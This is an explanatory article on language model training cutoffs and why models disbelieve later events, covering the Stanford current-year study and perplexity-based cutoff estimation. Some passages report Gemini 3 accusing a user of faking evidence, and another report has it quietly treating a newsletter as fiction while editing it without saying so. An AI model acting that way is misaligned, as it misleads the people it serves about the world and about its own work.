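# Training cutoffs and language models that disbelieve later events

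## What a training cutoff is and how models go wrong about it

A training cutoff, or knowledge cutoff, is the date of the latest text a language model learned from. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains a model, tests it and then offers it to the public for months or years, during which the knowledge from its training doesn't change. Usually this only leads to out-of-date answers. But some models have insisted that it was still the year of their cutoff, despite everything a user showed them, and some have called accurate news reports fabrications.

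### How a model learns, and why it has no clock

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and usually continues with training that rewards good answers.

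According to Anthropic, the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 included public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It may also have included feedback and other material from users. These sources may not all end on the same day, so a cutoff stated as a single month is somewhat simplified.

When training ends, the developer fixes the weights. Anything the model learns about the world after that has to reach it through the context, which is the text it receives at the time of use: instructions, the user's messages, attached documents, search results. The developer's own instructions usually come first, in a part of the context that developers call the system prompt. From the context and the weights the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

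*p*(next token | context; weights)

The software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation has no separate input for the date, so the same context produces the same probabilities in March and November. The model can infer that it is November only from words in the context that state the date or hint at it.

Developers therefore tend to write the date into the system prompt. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for instance, contains the model's cutoff, the end of June 2026, and a placeholder that the chat software replaces with the current date and time. A programmer who calls a model directly and doesn't add the date may leave the model without one. If asked for the year, the model then gives the answer its weights make most probable, and those weights come from text written before the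 cutoff.

### Four dates

The end of the training data is the earliest of four dates that people easily confuse. The release comes later, after the developer has finished post-training and testing. The last day of use is when the developer withdraws the model. The day of the conversation, which a user means by "today", can fall anywhere between release and withdrawal, or slightly before release for testers with early access.

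The important gap in any conversation is the time since the model's training data ended. On release day, this equals the time between cutoff and release, and it grows daily until the developer retires the model.

The table below gives these distances for four models in use in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both training data and reliable knowledge, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the September 2026 system prompt still lists among the company's most recent. Haiku's release date in the table comes from the model's identifier and may be slightly earlier than the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page states a cutoff but no release date, so the date here comes from an independent catalogue entry, also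 titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Where a developer names only a month, the count starts at the end of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Cutoff to release | Cutoff to a conversation on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months | 8 months |
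| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 1 October 2025 (identifier) | about 2 months | 14 months |

The gap between a model's training cutoff and the current date is fairly short at release, and most of it builds up afterwards. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when the model's newest training data will be 14 months old. The earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5 is 9 June 2027, more than 16 months after its cutoff. Both models are still available, although Anthropic's *Models overview* already recommends a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

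Models from the same company can also differ in how recent their knowledge is. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 5, with a cutoff of May 2026, alongside Claude Sonnet 5, with a cutoff of January 2026. A user who switched from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 in the middle of a conversation was then talking to a model whose cutoff was four months earlier.

### Three failures, and two things that resemble them

The plainest failure is insisting on an outdated date, or explaining away the right one, when the context supplies the right date. Guessing 2024 in 2026 is an understandable error if the context contains no date. An early case of a model insisting on the wrong date became famous in February 2023, when a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for showtimes for *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the year was still 2022 and the film had not come out yet, then argued with the user about it.

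*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a milder example. While helping with a script, the model came across dates from 2025. It wrote in its reasoning trace (the text that a model writes before its answer) that these were far in the future, probably because the clock on the user's machine was wrong. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for its error but repeated it by agreeing that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now". Google's *Gemini models* page dates the latest update of Gemini 2.5 Pro to June 2025, and Google states a cutoff of January 2025 for it. If the version on the forum had the same cutoff, the model believed the current date was earlier than the end of its own training data.

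False rejection occurs when a model judges a true report of an event after its training cutoff to be false, fabricated or fictional. ChatGPT did this in January 2026, when it denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The rejection sometimes appears only in a model's reasoning, not in its answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post by a regular user of several models, describes asking Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning trace included a remark that search results dated 2026 looked like satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a sign that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text treating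 the present as hypothetical.

A less noticeable error is for a model to misjudge its own cutoff. When asked where its knowledge ends, a model may give a date (the self-reported cutoff) that differs from the effective cutoff, the point at which tests show its knowledge of a subject failing. A model that places its cutoff too early disclaims knowledge it has. Placing it too late is worse, because the model then treats its training data as covering events that happened too late to be included.

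A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about last month's election is making none of these errors, because it has described its position correctly. Treating an unverified claim with caution is not a failure either, since people also type in hoaxes and invented quotations, and a model that believed every report would often make the opposite error, false acceptance. According to the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, when an event may fall after the cutoff, Claude "often can't know either way and says so". It should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated, suggest a web search, and neither confirm nor deny later claims that it cannot check.

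Suppose a user reports an event and the model's weights hold no trace of it. Let *a* be the probability of finding no trace if the event took place, and *b* the probability of finding no trace if it did not. The missing trace should multiply the odds that the report is true by *a*/*b*. For a world-famous event dated well before the cutoff, *a* is close to zero, because thousands of articles would have covered it, so the missing trace is strong evidence against the report. For an event after the cutoff, *a* and *b* are both practically 1, so the odds should not change. The report may still be implausible for other reasons, such as a doubtful source or a conflict with known facts, but the model's lack of any record of the event is not a reason to deny it.

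This also explains why the failures tend to occur together. A model that takes the year to be 2024 will treat a 2025 news report as a story about the future, which cannot be a true account of past events. A model that thinks its cutoff is later than it is will reason about new events as it would about old ones. Words such as "insists" and "takes" here describe the text models produce. Whether anything like a stored belief lies behind that text is a separate, harder question.

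### Karpathy and Gemini 3

The best-known case of a model refusing to believe the date involved Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI. He tried Gemini 3 through early access on 17 November 2025, the day before Google launched it (Elizabeth Reid, *Google Search with Gemini 3*, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) reproduces his account at length.

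Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It would not accept this and, in his words, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He then showed it news articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search results as evidence. The model called it all fake and accused him of having made it with generative AI. It claimed that genuine Wikipedia entries were machine-written, listing the "dead giveaways", and cited tiny details in the image thumbnails as signs that they were computer-generated.

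Because Karpathy himself supplied the evidence, a single hypothesis, that he was playing an elaborate joke, could explain anything he showed the model. Generative AI makes this hypothesis harder to refute, because people can now forge text and pictures of almost any event. Showing the model more evidence of the same kind therefore did not persuade it.

Karpathy later noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. When he did, the model searched the internet and reversed its position. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes its reply from a screenshot he posted: "My internal clock was wrong." The model apologised for "gaslighting" him when he had been telling the truth, and went back over the articles and images it had earlier called AI-generated. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025)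 reports that other users answered Karpathy's post with similar stories, some of them about trying to convince a model who a country's political leader was.

The model also generated an explanation, which was that its pre-training data ended in 2024 and that, without the live web, it had treated a past date as the present. This is a plausible guess, but the model produced it after the fact, without measuring anything in its weights. The explanation also omits a possibility Karpathy raised, that Google might have given him an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, a written instruction supported the wrong date and only a user's word contradicted it. The model's persistence in the error would then be due less to its training than the story suggests.

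A second report in Mowshowitz's article is harder to explain by a missing or outdated date. Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI, and the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning that Google displays, the model assumed this date was in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was a real model. It then returned the edits without indicating that it had treated her reporting as fiction.

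Mowshowitz also cites a user writing as Williawa, who said that the model doubted it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of sessions in the code editor Cursor, and sometimes doubted its web search results too. Neither Blair nor Williawa published a count of conversations, so their reports show that the behaviour occurred outside Karpathy's test, but not how often.

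## How a model comes to hold a current year

A model that receives no date will still name a year when a user asks for one. Alice Blair's exchange with Gemini 3 suggests that a model may also favour an old year when its prompt gives the right one. Training must therefore leave some trace of a "now" in the weights. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a detailed study published in August 2026 by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University, looks for that trace in the verb tense a model chooses after a given year and in the year it states when asked directly. The two resulting years are usually close in finished assistants, but they arise at different stages of training, and most attempts to change one leave the other roughly the same.

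### The year in a model's verb tenses

The words "In 1960 there" almost have to continue with "was" or "were", while "In 2090 there" calls for "will". Somewhere between these years the natural tense changes, and the point of change reveals roughly when a writer is writing. The Stanford group applied this to language models. They gave a model the words "In [year] there" for one year after another and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The associative current year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

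*p*(past | *y*) < *p*(present or future | *y*)

Present and future share a group because English often uses the same form for both. For example, "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". The five words together account for more than 90% of the probability on average in every model in the main test, so the rule leaves out little of it.

The numbers in this example are invented:

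| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2022 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 2023 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2024 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

This imaginary model's associative current year is 2023, because that is the first row in which the past tense is the less probable choice. None of the prompts includes the current date or a question about it.

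Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test on 13 base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. On average, the associative current year was 0.85 years, or about 10 months, from the end of the training data. The test works in whole years, and it was exactly right for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for two. All but one of the misses were too early. Llama 3.1-8B has training data up to December 2023 but changed tense at 2022. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, was off by an average of 2.71 years for the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense test's average error slightly, to about 9 months, but put OLMo2-7B's cutoff in January 2029, five years too late.

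The result doesn't depend on one wording. Six other sentence openings, among them "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced a similar change from past to present tense. The group also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and its present-tense version. The probability of both versions rose towards the cutoff and dropped sharply there. This confirms that the end of the data affects the model's predictions, but a drop in both versions is weaker evidence about tense than a crossover between them would be.

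### Where the associative year comes from

The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo 2 models and their training data, so outsiders can compare a model's behavior with the text it was trained on. Pre-training has a long stage on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture. The Stanford group sampled the data from both stages and made two counts. The first covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The second covered any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. The group then applied the same crossover rule to the raw counts.

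| | After or in stage 1 | After or in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of year and verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

When the training data changed, the models' associative year and the phrase counts moved forward together. Within each stage the associative year hardly moved, and it stayed the same through post-training. A simple tally of phrases comes close to reproducing the models' behaviour, so how often people follow a given year with "there was" or "there will be" may be enough to explain the associative year.

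Such frequencies may also explain why most of the errors were early. People keep writing about a year in the past tense for decades after it ends. If the data stop in December 2023, writers have had only twelve months to look back on 2022, but the data already contain all the plans and forecasts for that year. So the last years before a cutoff will look more like the future than they should.

Verb tense after a plain year was an unusually clean signal, but the signal disappeared when an event replaced the year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". On 29 such prompts for events from 2010 to 2028, OLMo 2 models predominantly used the past tense, even for events after the cutoff.

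They also asked about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, with three wordings for each. Base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts. For 81% they gave an outdated answer, and for 15% they gave one that had never been true. After supervised fine-tuning, models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A base model's answers about facts thus imply an earlier and much less definite current date than its verb tenses do. News reports consist mostly of named people and events, so the tense test may be weak evidence of how a model will treat them.

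### The year a model states

To measure the declarative current year, van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the year with ten prompts, averaged the answers, and rounded to a whole year. Base models got unfinished text to continue, such as "Today, the year is". Post-trained models got instructions or questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The software always took the most probable next token, so the answers were not random. The group also recorded the probability that a model assigned to the year it gave, which the table calls confidence.

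| Model and stage of training | Most common year in that stage's data | Declarative current year | Standard deviation across prompts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, pre-training stage 1 | 2008 | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| OLMo2-1B, pre-training stage 2 | 2010 | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
| OLMo2-1B, supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | 0.0 years | 60.0% |
| OLMo2-7B, pre-training stage 2 | 2010 | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
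| OLMo2-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | 0.0 years | 52.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the answers depended on the wording of the prompt. This makes sense for a program that continues documents, because "Story: The year is" could open a novel set in any period. The smaller model's answers varied most after its second stage, with a standard deviation of 15 years, while the larger model's varied much less. After fine-tuning, both models answered every prompt with 2023, with about ten times the earlier confidence. Later steps of post-training changed little.

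Fine-tuning could have this effect in two ways. It teaches a model to answer a question rather than just continue the text, which may be enough to make the answers agree. The fine-tuning data also mentions many years, most often 2023, and could supply the answer. To test these two explanations separately, the researchers went back to the pre-trained OLMo2-1B and fine-tuned it again several times. In a control run with unmodified data, the model again answered 2023.

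Another run used only the training examples without a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples and no years. This model also answered consistently, but its answer was 2021, and its confidence was 19%, compared with 47.5% for the control. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree. The year 2021 must have come from pre-training, or perhaps from undated hints in the remaining examples.

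Eight further runs kept all the examples but added a constant to every number between 1000 and 9999. With a shift of +200, an example about 2023 became one about 2223, and the model stated that the year was 2223. The other shifts ran from −35 to +35 years. Seven of the eight models stated exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was one year off. The years in the fine-tuning data therefore determine which year a model states. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on old example conversations could unintentionally teach it an old date.

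### Looking for the year inside the model

The two numbers could agree without having the same source. The group therefore changed the calculation inside OLMo2-7B to test whether both numbers depend on one stored "current year".

A model computes its next-token probabilities in a series of layers. At every layer, it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the MLP, processes each token separately.

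The first technique swaps activations between two prompts. Suppose the model reads "In 1985, there" and favours "was", then reads "In 2040, there" and favours "will". The researchers rerun the 1985 prompt, but at the year token they replace one component of the activations with the same component from the 2040 run. If this component carries the information that decides the tense, the model should now favour "will", although the prompt still contains 1985. An automatic search, trained on about 20,000 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, found such a component in layers 4 to 22. It was a single direction among thousands, so one number per layer was enough to control the tense.

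Several checks make it unlikely that this result is an artifact of the search. Swapping a random direction worked in only 14% of cases, exactly the share in which the tense didn't need to change. The search found nothing in a network with random weights. Swaps from prompts such as "In Amsterdam there" failed in most layers and never worked in more than 46% of cases. But swapping in the component from a number in arithmetic, the 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is", controlled the tense over 90% of the time at five of the early layers, though rarely at late ones. The early layers apparently treat any four-digit number of the right size as a year, and later layers distinguish actual dates.

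A second technique, the knockout, sets the output of attention or of the MLP to zero for one token over five layers in a row. If the answer changes a lot, that part of the calculation mattered. For verb tense, the early layers at the year and the late layers at the last word mattered. Earlier research had found much the same route when a model recalls a fact about a person or place. The year seems to work like a name, with "past" or "future" as a fact the model has learned about it.

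The group found no such route for the declarative year. They tested prompts for today's date and for the current year, each worded both as a question and as a short label for the model to complete, such as "Date today:". Each of these four wordings was preceded by ten different sets of examples in turn. The layers and tokens that mattered were fairly stable within one wording but differed between wordings. Often the first token of the prompt mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so zeroing it probably disrupts the calculation in general.

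Van Adrichem and colleagues infer from this contrast that the two years rely on separate mechanisms. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tense prompts nearly all had the same short form, while the direct questions varied in wording and format. The team also didn't report a swapping experiment for the declarative year. The knockouts may therefore have missed a shared component. Attempts to change the years provide better support for separate mechanisms, because two years drawn from a single stored date should change together.

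### Trying to change the year

The researchers tried three ways of giving OLMo2-1B a new current year. The simplest was a system prompt with the sentence "The current year is [target year]", tested for every year from 1900 to 2250. They used the control model from the fine-tuning experiments and a second model fine-tuned with the sentence "The current year is 2023" as a system prompt. The control model stated the target year in 50.7% of cases and was off by 6.82 years on average. The second model did so in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than half a year. Its fine-tuning had used only 2023 in that sentence, so it had learned to take the year from the prompt rather than repeat a fixed one.

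The associative year matched the target in only 1.4% of cases for the control model and 1.7% (six of the 351 target years) for the other. The tense changed somewhere between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt stated, so no more than twelve targets could have matched.

The second method was fine-tuning on shifted years, with the eight models described above. The third was weight editing, which calculates a small change to selected weights to alter particular associations without further training. The group used ROME, which changes a single fact, for the declarative year and MEMIT, which can change many associations at once, for the associative year. They trained MEMIT on sentences such as "In [year] they" so that the test phrase was new to the edited model.

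The table gives the declarative year first and the associative year second. The prompt column is for the model with the extra training.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the declarative year | Edit of the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
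| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two columns for weight editing are the clearest evidence that the year a model states is separate from the year its verb tenses imply. One edit could shift the stated year by two centuries without changing the tenses, and another could shift the year implied by the tenses by two centuries while the model still stated 2022.

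The results in the other two columns are more mixed than the paper's summary, which is that neither prompting nor fine-tuning shifts both years. Shifted fine-tuning failed completely for past years and for 2223, but it moved the associative year most or all of the way to 2029, 2041 and 2058. However, over the whole range from 1900 to 2250, the choice of tenses fitted the target year worse in the models for 2041 and 2058 than in any of the others. Prompting also succeeded for 2029. In practice, a developer needs to move a model forward by one or two years, and a success rate averaged over targets from 1900 to 2250 is a poor guide to such a small step.

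OLMo2-1B is tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights, so the group repeated the prompting test on larger and newer open models. They tried four of Google's Gemma 3 models and five of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models.

| Model | Declarative year matches the prompt | Associative year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
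| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

For the 1B model with the extra training, the same comparison contains slightly different figures from the main experiment, 94.0% and 2.0%.

Success did not rise steadily with model size. The best associative result, 53.3% for Qwen 3.5 27B, is well below the same model's perfect declarative score. Still, one sentence in the prompt moved this model's verb tenses to the exact year in about 187 of 351 cases, compared with six for OLMo2-1B. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the prompt set the verb tense correctly more often than it set the stated year correctly. The associative year is therefore much harder to change by prompting in some models than in others, and nobody yet knows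 why.

The largest model in these tests has 27 billion weights. The commercial models in the best-known cases of disbelief are closed, so outsiders can't edit their weights or trace their calculations. Developers of commercial chatbots put dates in their system prompts, but the Stanford results suggest that this reliably gets a model to state the right year only if the model was trained to use the date.

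A bigger gap is that van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model's associative year predicts how it treats news, though they cite Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 as an example of the harm a wrong current year can do. A model might write "In 2026 there will be" and still accept an article about an event in 2026, or use up-to-date verb tenses and reject it. An experiment would have to change the associative year, for instance with MEMIT, and then count how many true reports the model rejects.

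### Which year's facts a model uses

Before the Stanford study, research on a model's sense of time mostly examined the facts in its answers. Many questions have a different correct answer each year, and a model has usually read several of those answers. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues built a set of 20,148 such questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They checked which year's answers a model's replies matched best. Llama 2's replies best matched the answers for 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022.

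"Set the Clock" uses the term "temporal chaos" for this condition, in which a model may have learned the newer answer but still gives an older one because the question doesn't indicate which is wanted. The paper suggests that models may favor older facts because less text about recent ones exists by the time the training data end. If so, the same shortage may make both a model's facts and its verb tenses lag behind its cutoff.

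Zhao and colleagues also tried to move the model to a target year. They scored replies from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answers for that year. The largest Llama 2 model originally scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, 62% above the original score, even though the test questions then contained no date. For 2010, fine-tuning raised the score to 2.8 times the original.

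The team had chosen training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, and a control run with answers from random years did not move the model towards the recent past. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have mostly changed which of its known answers the model gave. Prompting did almost as well, so a written date can strongly affect which facts a model uses, at least when worked examples accompany it. The study did not measure verb tense or ask the model for the year, and fine-tuning may not have changed the model's tense or the year it would have given.

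In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned a model on text from one month or year, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get what they called a time vector. Adding this vector to the original model improved its performance on text from that period. Adding a mixture of two time vectors improved its performance on text from the time between their two periods.

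More recently, in *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations as it wrote, without changing its weights. This pushed its language towards Old, Middle or Early Modern English, or older forms of Chinese. These eras span centuries, so the experiment has little bearing on whether a model takes the year to be 2024 or 2026.

Most recent work with prompts has tried to make models act as if their knowledge ended earlier than it does. Researchers who want to test forecasting on past events need a model that ignores how those events turned out, and the easiest way is to give it an earlier cutoff date in the prompt. Disbelief is the reverse problem, because the model lacks the later knowledge and should accept it from the context. But like the Stanford prompts, this work tests how far a written date can override what a model learned in training.

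*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that prompting a model to answer as if its training had ended earlier works better when the question is directly about something that later changed. Given an earlier cutoff, three large models switched to the older answer in about 82.5% of cases when the question was about a changed fact, such as who is president, but in only about 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. One indirect question was when the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a cutoff of 2018. A model without later knowledge should answer 2020, the planned year, but a model that uses what it learned about the pandemic will answer 2021. Models that write out their reasoning first did much better on indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding in about 72% of cases.

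*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that was harder to pass just by avoiding the forbidden facts. The researchers asked nine models for the probability of 477 events and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' real cutoffs and others after. If the instruction worked, forecasts for both groups should have been equally accurate. It closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy, and 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned an event after January 2023, but their forecasts were still more accurate for events before their real cutoffs.

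In this test the reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, although they did better in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The two tests may measure different things, since a reasoning model can work out which answer a question about the past requires without its forecasts becoming any less informed.

Models keep to an assigned cutoff somewhat better when they first write it down. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 historical events whose dates Llama 3.3 70B knew. Each prompt set the cutoff at the year of the event or up to nine years before it and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the required answer was "no". With a plain instruction, the model gave that answer in 72% of cases on average. In other runs it first restated the cutoff in one sentence, and in some of these it also recalled relevant facts with their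 years. Doing both raised the share to 89.5%, and in the rest the model still confirmed an event that its restated cutoff should have ruled out.

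## Why models misjudge where their knowledge ends

A model without a date in its context could still estimate the year from its training cutoff, but most models misstate that cutoff when asked, usually by naming a date that is too early. Often there is no single correct date, because a model's knowledge of different subjects can end years apart.

### Stated, effective and self-reported cutoffs

The stated cutoff comes from the developer, who knows when text collection stopped. It describes the training data, which may differ from what the model retained. Anthropic therefore publishes a second date for its models, "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, five months before Anthropic's stated training data cutoff of July 2025. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, publish no cutoff for some models.

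A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing models with past events, warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date. The release date is the only firm upper limit, though a developer can still add later facts through the system prompt.

A self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked where its training data ends. The model has no record of that data to consult, so it generates the date the same way it generates any other text. The date may come from example conversations in post-training, from the system prompt, or from web pages that quote an older chatbot's self-reported cutoff.

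The effective cutoff takes more work to find. A tester gives the model documents, news questions or economic statistics from successive months and looks for the point where it does worse. Testers can also estimate the date with the verb-tense test described earlier.

### "Dated Data" and the version a model predicts best

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

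perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Text that a model read in training, especially if it read it many times, tends to have a low perplexity.

Wikipedia suits this method because each article exists in many dated versions. The team downloaded monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

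Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best predicted versions of Wikipedia from March 2020, the same month as the copy in the Pile. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, best predicted versions from the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for passages that resembled the Wikipedia articles and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. RedPajama's data included the new copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

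Many of the old copies came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online in 2023, including pages that someone copied from Wikipedia in 2016 and never updated. A developer who combines several crawls to get fresher data may collect the same old page several times.

Developers run software to remove such duplicates, but it misses many of them. C4, a dataset built from a single web crawl from April 2019, was filtered to remove repeated three-sentence passages, but Cheng and colleagues still found pairs of pages in it that differed only in their spaces and line breaks. The Falcon models' web dataset excluded Wikipedia's own pages, but a model trained only on that dataset still predicted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied the articles.

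The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times by design. In a Pythia model trained without these repeats, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff thus depends on how often each version of a text occurs in the data, and a single recent copy may have little influence.

This also helps explain why the method did poorly when van Adrichem and colleagues compared it with their tense test. They took the published results for eight models, ran the original code on five more, and counted any gap between the method's estimate and the end of a model's training data as error. But a model can have read text from 2023 and still fit the Wikipedia of 2019 best. Outsiders can check this explanation only for models with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The perplexity test needs the probability of each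 token, which rules out most commercial models.

### Publication lag

Even with every duplicate removed, training data would cover the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen. This lag may also be why the verb-tense test usually gives a slightly early date.

In this invented example, writers eventually publish 10,000 articles about each month's events. They publish 30% immediately and 80% within a year, with the share rising steadily in between. The training data contain everything published up to the end of December 2025.

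| Month the articles are about | Age at the cutoff | Share already published | Articles in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 12 months | 80% | 8,000 |
| June 2025 | 6 months | 55% | 5,500 |
| September 2025 | 3 months | 42.5% | 4,250 |
| December 2025 | 0 months | 30% | 3,000 |

Suppose a model counts a month as known if its training data contain at least half of the coverage that month will eventually get. Coverage reaches 50% after 4.8 months, so July 2025 is the last month to qualify. The model would place its cutoff five months too early, even though the data are complete up to the last day. With a threshold of 80%, the error would be a year. A model that judges by how much it has learned about each month should therefore assume that its cutoff is later than it seems.

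No experiment has shown that models estimate their cutoffs in this way, but the fading is visible in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese language model with a cutoff of 1840. The study tested the model on histories that later authors compiled, which narrate events year by year on both sides of the cutoff. It measured surprisal, the number of bits per character the model needs to predict a passage, and divided it by a modern model's surprisal on the same passage, since some passages are hard for any model.

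The result was "a ramp, not a step", and the ramp started before 1840. Court chronicles made up most of the training text from the Qing dynasty, and those in the data ended in 1820. Officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856, after the cutoff. News and web pages appear much sooner after events than court chronicles did, so the ramp in a chatbot should last months or a few years. Publication lag may be why Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends five months before its data, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

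### Testing models on the news

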